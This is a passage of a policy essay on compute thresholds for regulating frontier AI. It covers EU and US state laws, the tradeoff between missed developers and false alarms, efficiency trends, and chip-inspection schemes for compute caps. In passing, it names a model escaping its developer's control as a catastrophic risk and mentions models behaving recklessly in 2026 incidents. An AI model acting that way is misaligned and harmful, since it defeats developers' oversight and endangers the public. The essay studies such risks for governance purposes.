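| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
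| Disclosure statement | None | Large developers, from January 2027, renewed every two years | Large developers, from January 2027, renewed every year |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

The disclosure statement is the main addition in New York. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The company only has to file the statement and pay its share of the office's costs. No official has to approve the model, as one would under a licensing system. The statement must list the company's names, offices, major owners and contacts. Illinois has copied this requirement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the most significant difference in Illinois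 is that large developers will also need a yearly independent audit from 2028.

None of these state laws lets a developer avoid coverage by showing that its model is harmless. A model above 10²⁶ FLOP remains a frontier model regardless of its test results. This matters less than it would in the EU, because the states mostly require companies to publish and report information. By Heim and Koessler's reasoning, a rough measurement can justify such inexpensive duties.

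The states leave the second stage largely to the companies. Each large developer sets its own capability thresholds and describes them in its framework. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. This definition is about half of a risk threshold in Koessler and colleagues' sense, because it specifies how severe the harm must be but sets no numerical limit on its likelihood.

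A company that sets a weak capability threshold could therefore follow its framework and still release a dangerous model. But following the framework is a legal duty. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same clause covers missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents. It applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties under the law but face no penalty under that clause.

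These laws are modest partly because stricter bills failed. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which also used a compute threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's analysis covering rules up to June 2026, finds that most of the bills that became law mirrored industry practice. California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all of them were reporting enough. For a company that already had a good framework, the main change was that breaking it could now be illegal.

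Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the laws also cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which includes practically every major frontier developer in the world. The law firm counts only a handful of models above 10²⁶ FLOP today but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

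### The federal order that came first

The first compute threshold to take effect anywhere was in a US federal order, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which also required reports on large computing clusters. Its general threshold covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a much lower threshold of 10²³ covered models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. As of July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above the general threshold, although researchers estimated that one model had crossed the biological one.

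The order required companies to notify the government about covered models they were developing or planning to develop. They also had to report how they protected the weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not require companies to run these tests or adopt particular security measures. Heim and Koessler thought the reporting duty would push companies to do both anyway, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

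They were less sure about the biological threshold. Researchers had not established that more compute reliably makes specialized biological tools more capable, and these tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do. A threshold low enough to cover them could apply to many developers.

President Trump revoked the order, and none of the three state laws has restored the part most useful for compute monitoring, which was the duty to tell a government about a large training run in advance. The US government has said it wants a federal framework that would override the state laws, according to CSIS. Until Congress passes one, a developer's binding duties as the owner of a large model will mostly come from the states and the EU.

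### A worked example

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, had $600 million in revenue last year, and offers the model to users in Europe and the United States. With the H100 chips and 40% efficiency assumed earlier, the training took about 870,000 chip-days, or 29 days on 30,000 chips.

The model's training compute is three times the EU threshold. The company must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties unless it can rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is either 3% of its turnover, which is $18 million, or €15 million, which is about the same amount.

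In California, the company has no duties as a frontier developer, because the model used less than a third of the compute set as the law's threshold. The company's $600 million in revenue doesn't change this. The same will be true in New York and Illinois when their laws start to apply, and it would have been true under the federal order.

Small changes to the example can move a company between these categories:

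| Developer | EU duties for systemic risk | Duties under the three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| One model at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $600 million revenue | Yes, unless rebutted | None |
| The same model after another 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning | Yes, unless rebutted | Heavier duties |
| Three separate models at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, $600 million revenue | Yes, for each model, unless rebutted | None |
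| One model at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $400 million revenue | Yes, unless rebutted | Lighter duties |
| One model at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, $600 million revenue | Only if the Commission designates it | None |

The extra reinforcement learning brings the total for one model to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This makes the company a frontier developer under the state laws and, because of its revenue, a large one. If lawmakers had followed Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the main training run, the total would have stayed at 3 × 10²⁵. They gave this advice in 2024, when fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much compute as the main run, and argued that measuring every later version would be impractical. Whether the law counts later training matters more as developers put more compute into it.

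The three separate models together use more compute than the model that crosses the state threshold. The company would still stay outside all three laws, because the states count each model by itself instead of adding up all the company's training.

The revenue test doesn't count money from investors, so a startup could raise several billion dollars, train one of the largest models in the world and still have only the lighter duties. If a large company controlled the startup, the test would count both companies' revenues together and the heavier duties would apply.

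### Who learns about the training run

In the original example, the company counts the operations that determine whether the model meets the threshold, and the European Commission finds out about the model because the company tells it. No US authority finds out through these laws. The cloud provider knows how many chips the company rented and for how long, but neither the AI Act's notification rule nor the state laws require the provider to report the run.

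Even a company well above 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't have to give California a compute figure. The law requires transparency reports to include details such as the languages a model supports, but not how much compute was used to train it. A regulator could learn from the reports which companies consider themselves covered, but would have no compute figure to compare with a cloud provider's bills. The summaries of internal risk could alert the state to a model before its release, but only large developers send them, and only if they have decided they are covered.

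The best-known developers are unlikely to escape notice, since they announce their largest models and the models' rough size is widely known. The doubtful cases will be companies near the threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Suppose a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data. The EU's method counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. The state laws don't mention synthetic data, so the company could argue that its total is 9 × 10²⁵ and that it has no duties under them.

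The penalty for failing to disclose is also small compared with the cost of training. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer that fails to file its disclosure statement in New York will face a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. It could owe much more for failing to publish its framework. But the state would first have to show that the company had crossed the threshold, and the law gives it no routine source of compute records.

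California may eventually address this. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, though only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether people outside the company can verify this. New York could act sooner, because its new office decides what else the disclosure statement must contain and could ask each large developer for the size and dates of its training runs.

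## How well compute picks out the developers to examine

A compute threshold works like a medical screening test, which sorts a large group of people cheaply so that doctors can concentrate on a few. Like any screening test, it produces both missed cases (developers that warrant examination but stay below the threshold) and false alarms (developers above the threshold that don't warrant it).

### What each error costs

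Suppose that 40 developers train general-purpose models and that 8 of them warrant examination, because their models are dangerous or their precautions are weak. A compute threshold flags 15 developers, 7 of them rightly:

| | Warrants examination | Doesn't warrant it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| Total | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The threshold flags 15 of the 40 developers, including 7 of the 8 that matter. The other 8 it flags are false alarms. If a full examination takes one examiner a year, the regulator needs 15 examiners, compared with 40 to examine every developer. Eight of the 15 will spend the year on developers that didn't need examining.

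Suppose the regulator has only 10 examiners. If it picks 10 of the 15 flagged developers at random, it will reach 4.7 of the 7 on average. More than three of the original 8 will then go unexamined on average, one because the threshold missed it and the rest because examiners were assigned to false alarms. The filter is still well worth having, because picking 10 at random from all 40 developers would reach only 2 of the 8 on average.

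The best threshold also depends on staffing. Suppose a lower threshold would flag 25 developers, including all 8 that warrant examination, while a higher one would flag 8 developers, including 5 that warrant it. If each examiner can examine one developer, 10 examiners would carry out 3.2 useful examinations on average under the lower threshold and 5 under the higher one. With 25 examiners, the lower threshold would be better, because they could examine every flagged developer and reach all 8 instead of 5.

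A false alarm ends when the examiners finish their work, but a missed developer can keep training and releasing models, and the regulator may not notice until something goes wrong. The regulator can also count its false alarms much more easily, because it has examined those companies. To estimate how many developers it had missed, it would have to examine some of the 25 it didn't flag, and a random sample of 5 would have only a one in five chance of including the missed developer.

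A real regulator wouldn't know the numbers in the left-hand column of the table in advance. There is no agreed way to decide which developers warrant examination, so arguments about compute thresholds mostly concern what might cause errors, with little direct evidence of how often errors happen.

### An early critique

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made an early case against the thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Ansari quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

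Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on Hooker's essay, gives examples of small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B did better than Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. The primer attributes such results to better data, better training methods and new model designs. It warns that developers could adjust their training to stay below a threshold, and that regulators could end up examining large models that are no more dangerous than the small ones they ignore.

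The examples are weaker evidence than they look because they compare parameter counts, not training compute. Compute also depends on the amount of training data, so a small model may have used more compute than its size suggests. Cohere also had an interest in the outcome, since it is a developer that would be subject to such rules, and two of the successful small models were its own.

Heim and Koessler could accept much of Hooker's argument. They say compute thresholds are one tool among many and are not sufficient for regulating general-purpose AI. They also consider it misguided to debate whether capability thresholds would be better, because a regulator can use both. Even if compute is shown to be a rough guide to risk, regulators deciding whether to stop using it as a filter would also need to know whether another filter would make fewer errors at a similar cost.

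### Efficiency

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Take the slowest rate that Barnett cites, a threefold reduction each year, and a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today:

- After one year: 10²⁶ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- After two years: 10²⁶ ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- After three years: 10²⁶ ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A regulator who set a threshold of 10²⁶ because of this capability could start missing developers within months. At the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, this would happen after just over two years.

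Developers also differ in efficiency at any one time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in training methods.

These gains weaken a threshold less than the arithmetic suggests, because the leading companies have mostly used them to build better models, not cheaper ones. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. The first company to reach a new capability will therefore usually be well above the threshold, which will instead miss companies that reach the capability a year or two later. A regulator who mainly wants early warning of new dangers could accept that. It is a bigger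 problem if the capability is as dangerous when the tenth company has it as when the first does, as might be true of help with a biological weapon.

Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a highly promising alternative. This measure adjusts training compute for improvements in efficiency, so a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years from now would count as 10²⁶ in the example above. But developers keep their best methods secret, so a regulator would have to estimate each company's efficiency or ask the company for it.

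### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, used to take almost all of the model's training compute. That began to change in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry estimates that the later stages of training had grown to 10% to 20% of the total.

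The EU and the three states count this later training, but total compute may still understate what the model can do if reinforcement learning adds more capability per operation than pretraining. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI thinks it probably used less than 10²⁵.

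A regulator using compute to look for developers would still have found OpenAI, because it had also trained larger models. A company that trains only efficient models is harder to find. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a reasoning model in January 2025 and quickly became one of the best-known developers in the world. Epoch AI's list of the 33 models it believed had reached 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025 includes none from DeepSeek.

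Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a training technique that failed to improve the model, or count the compute twice when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning after its release, every use of it might count as training. They also describe a developer that uses a large model to discover a better design and then trains a small model using that design, which raises the question of whether the small model should be covered because it depends on the large one. Regulators could answer these questions, but two states might answer them differently, and companies near the threshold would have a reason to argue for whichever answer kept them below it.

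Most of this matters little for a rough filter. A dispute over 10% of the total can't bring a company that is five times over the threshold back under it, and regulators can publish rules to settle the disputes that could change the result. According to Ansari, Erben and colleagues have already proposed a way to define, measure and update the EU's count.

### Inference

Training compute doesn't measure any gains from letting a finished model reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. In Ansari's example, a capability requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if the developer compensates by using more compute at inference.

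Adding inference compute does not always make a model much more capable. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) includes a test in which performance kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, but it also warns that models often reach a plateau. If a model as capable as GPT-4 were given 100,000 times its usual inference compute, most of the increase might add little. Getting past such a plateau takes substantial research, which favors companies that already have many researchers. Cost is becoming less of an obstacle, though. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the equivalent price for any earlier transformative technology.

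Ansari's *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 review, compares the EU's AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary code, and finds that none of them attaches any duty to inference. The three state laws, which are not in the comparison, also count only training compute. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for initial screening.

Lawmakers can't easily add inference compute to the total. A model's training compute is fixed until someone trains it further, but its inference compute depends on how each customer uses it. The same model could be below a combined threshold when it answers a simple question and above it when a customer lets it work on a problem for a week. Ball and Ramakrishnan add the case of a system that runs hundreds of small models in parallel. Each model is far below the threshold, but the whole system might be as dangerous as one large model. *Inference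 Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a second, lower training threshold might help, though this would flag more developers.

The European Commission can also designate a model that is below the EU's compute threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the Commission to depend heavily on the threshold anyway, because its AI Office doesn't have the staff to search the whole field. Officials can keep track of a few famous companies without a precise rule, but Caputo worries that reasoning techniques will let many more companies reach the frontier, and that officials will then lose track of them.

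### Models trained on other models' outputs

A developer can train a small model, the student, on text that a larger model, the teacher, has written. This is called distillation, and it can give the student much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Suppose the teacher has 1 trillion parameters and its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens. Another company has the teacher write 2 trillion tokens and uses them to train a student with 100 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, with six operations per parameter and token for training and two for generating text:

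- Training the teacher: 6 × 10¹² × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- Writing the training text: 2 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Training the student: 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Even under the EU's method, which counts the compute used to produce synthetic data, the student's total is 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the EU threshold. That total leaves out the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the teacher, whose capabilities the student copies.

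The threshold would still flag the developer of the teacher model. Examining that company could show what the teacher model can do, which would give the regulator some idea of what its student models might be able to do. It wouldn't show whether the second company had copied the safeguards along with the abilities.

### How many models the thresholds will cover

While these four trends push some capable models below the thresholds, the growth of computing pushes many ordinary ones above them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models developers will have released above each threshold. Their method has five steps:

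1. They project the total compute used for AI. One source suggested growth of 3.4-fold a year and another 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produces about 4.1-fold.
2. They assume that 40% of this compute goes to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They assume that the largest training run of each year takes between 5% and 50% of that training compute.
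4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of 10 of the largest get about 90% of the compute, and each tenfold step down in size gets roughly a tenth as much as the step above.
5. They fill each size range with randomly chosen models until the compute runs out, count the models above each threshold, and repeat the process 1,000 times.

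The table gives the median forecast for the end of each year, with the range that held 90% of the results in brackets:

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020 through 2023, every actual count fell within their 90% range. This is a weak test because they had used data from the same years to build the model. Their database of notable AI models also leaves out many smaller ones, so the true numbers may be higher. But some of the AI models will never reach the European market or will fall outside the EU's definition of general-purpose AI.

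Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from investment in the largest training run rather than from total compute. It reaches a similar median of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from about 10 to 80. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

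So far, counts of models are consistent with the forecast for the lower threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were probably below but couldn't rule out. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 45. The picture is less clear for the higher threshold. The law firm Crowell & Moring counted only a handful of models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, while Kumar and Manning's forecast range for the end of that year starts at 12.

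A low public count doesn't prove that the forecast was too high, because developers publish little about their training. Epoch AI rated its compute estimate as high-precision for only 9 of the 33 models and gave no figure for 8, because it could not estimate them. The estimates it labels speculative may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, so a model with a speculative estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be below the EU threshold or above the states' threshold.

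### Models and developers

If regulators examine companies instead of models, their work will grow more slowly than Kumar and Manning's figures suggest. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. An examiner who has already learned how OpenAI protects its weights and approves releases won't have to start again for its next model.

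Not every additional model above the threshold is a false alarm. If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can give serious help to an attacker, it remains dangerous after a hundred companies have trained one like it. The false alarms are the models that the threshold covers only because compute has become cheap. Inflection-2 may be one. It was trained in 2023 with 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just enough to reach the EU's threshold, and Grok-3 used about 46 times as much a little over a year later.

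### Raising the threshold

A regulator could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that would do this automatically. At the start of each quarter, the regulator would find the largest training run so far, and the rule would cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models a year under this rule, with no upward trend through 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around that forecast, although the 90% range is wide, from 6 to 35.

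Raising the threshold increases the number of missed cases. Suppose the threshold starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and rises 4.4-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of growth in training compute, while the compute needed for a particular dangerous capability starts at the same level and falls threefold a year. After two years, the threshold is 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the capability needs 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could reach the capability with less than a hundredth of the compute that would bring it to the regulator's attention.

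The right compute threshold depends on what the regulator is looking for. Toner and Fist, summarizing a series of expert workshops on regulating frontier AI, distinguish models at the cutting edge from models above a certain level of risk. A threshold that rises as the cutting edge advances suits a regulator who wants to learn what the newest models can do, which is where Toner and Fist would start. A regulator who wants to find every model that could help with a biological weapon needs a threshold that stays fixed or even falls, and enough staff to deal with the false alarms.

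Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest training run to set a moving threshold. Developers often keep that secret, so regulators would have to get it from compute records or mandatory reports.

### Covering companies by their spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose an entity-based trigger, which covers a company based on its size or spending rather than its models. In their example, the law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one.

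Their practical reason is that the leading companies change much more slowly than their models, so lawmakers without technical training could keep such a rule up to date. They expect it to cover very few companies, which would protect startups and let the government concentrate its limited expertise. The rule would also avoid most of the counting problems described above, because money spent on a failed run still counts as research spending.

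Many dangers come from the company rather than from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method that would let a foreign government build powerful models of its own. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a dangerous release. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They contrast banks with drugmakers, whose actions rarely make a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory. US regulators accordingly oversee many financial firms as companies but approve drugs one at a time.

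Unlike the revenue test in the state laws, a spending rule would cover a startup with no customers if it spent enough on research. However, a company with modest other costs could train a model using 10²⁶ FLOP and stay well below the $1 billion threshold, since Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for such a run would cost about $70 million.

Companies might try to avoid the rule by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already treat firms under common control as one in banking, bankruptcy and labor law. They also expect evasion to be easy to spot, since so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

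Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that the rule would miss dangerous companies. If the ability to help with biological weapons spread to models well behind the frontier, many developers of such models would spend far less than $1 billion. The two accept that entity-based rules might then not be enough by themselves, and say they have no very good answer for the remaining risks. But they maintain that the largest developers would still need separate attention, because their models would have abilities that nobody had seen before.

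### California's doubts about company size

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took a less favorable view of rules based on company size in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which appeared a few weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. California's governor had asked these academics for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. They concluded that generic developer-level thresholds seemed "generally undesirable". They pointed to DeepSeek as a small company with a very influential model, and noted that even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had relatively few employees. A rule based on size could also cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

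The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Bommasani and colleagues were mainly worried about customary measures such as the number of employees. Ball and Ramakrishnan would count only spending on general-purpose AI research, so their rule would cover an AI company with a small staff and a very large chip budget, but not a large retailer trying out chatbots. DeepSeek is still a problem for their proposal, because a spending rule, like a compute threshold, would miss a company that achieves a lot with little money.

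Bommasani and colleagues didn't want lawmakers to rely on training compute alone either. They recommend three questions for comparing possible triggers. The answers for three common choices are roughly these:

| Trigger | When is it known? | How hard is it to measure? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Fairly established methods, with disputes over synthetic data and distillation | Possibly, through whoever runs the data center |
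| Results of risk tests | After training | Little agreement on which tests to trust | Yes, by repeating the tests |
| Number of users | After release | Difficult for models that anyone can download | Only with some way to monitor the market |

They conclude, much as Heim and Koessler do, that if lawmakers use compute at all, it may work best as an initial filter. They also stress the need for outside checks. Under an earlier New York law on AI, companies decided for themselves whether the rules applied to them, and noncompliance was widespread. Compute monitoring could give a regulator evidence about companies that had not come forward.

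### Combining triggers

Lawmakers could use a capability trigger instead of proxies, covering any developer whose model shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give companies a reason not to look for such abilities. The trigger would also come too late for duties that should apply during training, because a model is hard to test while its developer is still changing it. A capability trigger fits better as the second stage that Heim and Koessler recommend.

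If a company must meet two tests to be covered, there will be fewer false alarms but more missed cases than with one test alone. The state laws take this approach for their heavier duties, which apply only to companies that pass both a compute test and a revenue test. Covering companies that meet either test means fewer missed cases but more false alarms. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss both kinds of rule, and see a law that uses a compute trigger but regulates the whole company as a sensible intermediate step.

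Toner and Fist describe a similar choice. A government can set a high threshold and add models that meet other criteria, or set a low one and let companies show that they should be exempt. Under the first option, the regulator has to find the developers that the threshold misses. The second saves the regulator some of that searching by making companies prove that they are harmless, but it requires staff who can judge the proof.

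A short second check could help the regulator with 10 examiners. Suppose it spends two weeks on each of the 15 flagged developers, looking at published test results and numbers of users. This takes 30 weeks, or about 0.6 of an examiner's year. Suppose also that the check clears 6 of the 8 false alarms but wrongly clears one of the 7 developers that warrant examination. The regulator can then examine all 8 remaining developers, including 6 that warrant it, compared with 4.7 before. It also has more than one examiner left over to follow up whistleblower reports about companies below the threshold.

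### Errors in a trigger and in a replacement

Even with a perfect trigger, the regulator would have most of its work left to do. A more accurate trigger reduces the number of developers to examine, but not the skill or access needed to examine each one. If a trigger flagged exactly the right 8 developers, the regulator would still need 8 examiners for a year.

Errors become more serious if a compute limit replaces examination. When crossing a threshold only triggers an examination, other evidence can still lead examiners to a company that the threshold missed. But a company that builds a dangerous model below a compute cap has broken no rule, and a government that has relied on the cap may have no examiners to send. A false alarm also does more harm under a cap, because it stops a harmless model from being built, while a needless examination only takes some of the developer's time.

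The two uses also need opposite adjustments over time. A regulator short of staff will want to raise a trigger as more companies cross it, but a government that wants a cap to keep ruling out the same capability has to lower it as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach that capability falls threefold a year, a cap that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP has to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. The lower cap will apply to many more developers and to much smaller clusters of chips.

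## Compute limits in place of examining developers

If governments set a limit on training compute low enough that no model trained within it was dangerous, they might be able to do without examining developers. It would matter much less whether a company tested its models well or told the truth about the results, since even a careless company would have nothing dangerous to release.

### The case for a cap

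A cap would avoid several weaknesses of examination. Tests can miss a problem even when the developer is honest. Anthropic's pre-release tests, for example, did not reveal how recklessly its models would behave in the incidents of 2026. Tests also come only after training has begun, whereas a government can limit compute in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that a limit on what models can do would be preferable, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training.

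Rival countries may also find a cap easier to agree on. US and Chinese officials would have little reason to trust safety reports about each other's companies. But each country could send inspectors to count the other's chips, and the inspectors wouldn't have to judge whether a company's safety team was competent.

The argument depends on three premises:

1. Governments know roughly how much training compute a dangerous model needs, and they set the cap below that amount.
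2. Training above the cap takes so many chips that inspectors would notice it.
3. Little danger comes from models below the cap, from models that already exist, or from the ways people use either.

Barnett gives a shorter version, in which a cap works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and any model that a developer can train below the cap is harmless. A government that stopped examining developers would rely completely on these two conditions, because it would have few other ways to learn that one had failed.

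### How inspectors would check

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs. It has three parts:

1. Software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, with enough detail to prove how the run produced the weights in the snapshots.
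3. Governments track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can gather a large stock that inspectors don't know about.

A snapshot that matched none of the developer's records would be evidence of an undeclared run. The inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips, because a large run leaves snapshots on thousands of them. The scheme would also keep the developer's data and methods confidential. It would not cover older chips, small training runs or copies of finished models.

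The MIRI draft applies similar ideas to nearly all AI chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared to an international body. Each country would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days, including the location, type and number of chips, and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors at the declared sites could use cameras, measure power and rerun some of the declared work to check what the chips had been used for. If these methods didn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

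The draft's 16-chip limit follows from its limits on training. By its calculations, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where training becomes illegal. A hobbyist with a few chips would be unlikely to break either rule by accident.

Inspectors would have to do much of this work in person at first, because the hardware is not ready. Ansari rates twenty hardware mechanisms from deployable now to speculative, and finds that those most needed for a treaty are the least mature. Cloud billing records are available today, but a tamper-resistant meter inside the chip, which would count operations and could stop them at a set limit, still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate that developing such mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years, and getting them into enough chips would take another 4 years. If the compute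 needed for a dangerous model kept falling threefold a year, the cap would have to be about 420 to 6,600 times lower by then.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors. The paper divides enforcement into keeping monitored facilities within the rules, making sure new chips go to those facilities, and finding the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten expect known methods to be enough for monitored facilities and new chips. As a last resort, inspectors could cut the power to a building, and governments could halt production at the few factories that make AI chips.

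Existing chips are a harder problem, although Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Large training runs may still be hidden, a problem that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to grow as the cap falls. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, so legal or political obstacles could stop an agreement sooner.

### Forbidden and regulated amounts

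Only four of the eight proposals say how much compute is too much. One is the MIRI draft. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Koopmanschap and Barten, the first of whom also worked on the Al Ramiah proposal, separate the amounts that each would forbid from the smaller amounts that it would allow under regulation:

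| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Training regulated above | Computing speed forbidden above | Computing speed regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Not given | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) |
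| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

In the proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, "regulated" means that developers need a license. The MIRI draft calls its version "monitoring", but developers would also need approval before they started. The draft sets a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models. Miotti and colleagues would require a license for changes that make a model more capable, but they do not specify an amount of compute.

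The highest proposed cap on training, 10²⁷ FLOP, is 1,000 times the lowest, MIRI's 10²⁴. At 40% efficiency, the chips OpenAI had in December 2025 could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 24 minutes and 10²⁷ in about 17 days. xAI used roughly 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok-3, about 460 times the MIRI cap but within the total that Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would allow with a license. However, their limits on computing speed would have stretched the run, at 40% efficiency, to at least three and a half years under the Miotti limit and more than four months under Aguirre's.

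Without a speed limit, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP replaces very little examination of developers. Most frontier models of 2025 would probably have fallen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, where someone has to decide whether to grant a license. To replace examination, the cap would have to be much closer to MIRI's, low enough to forbid the models that now make examination seem necessary.

### Examination below the cap

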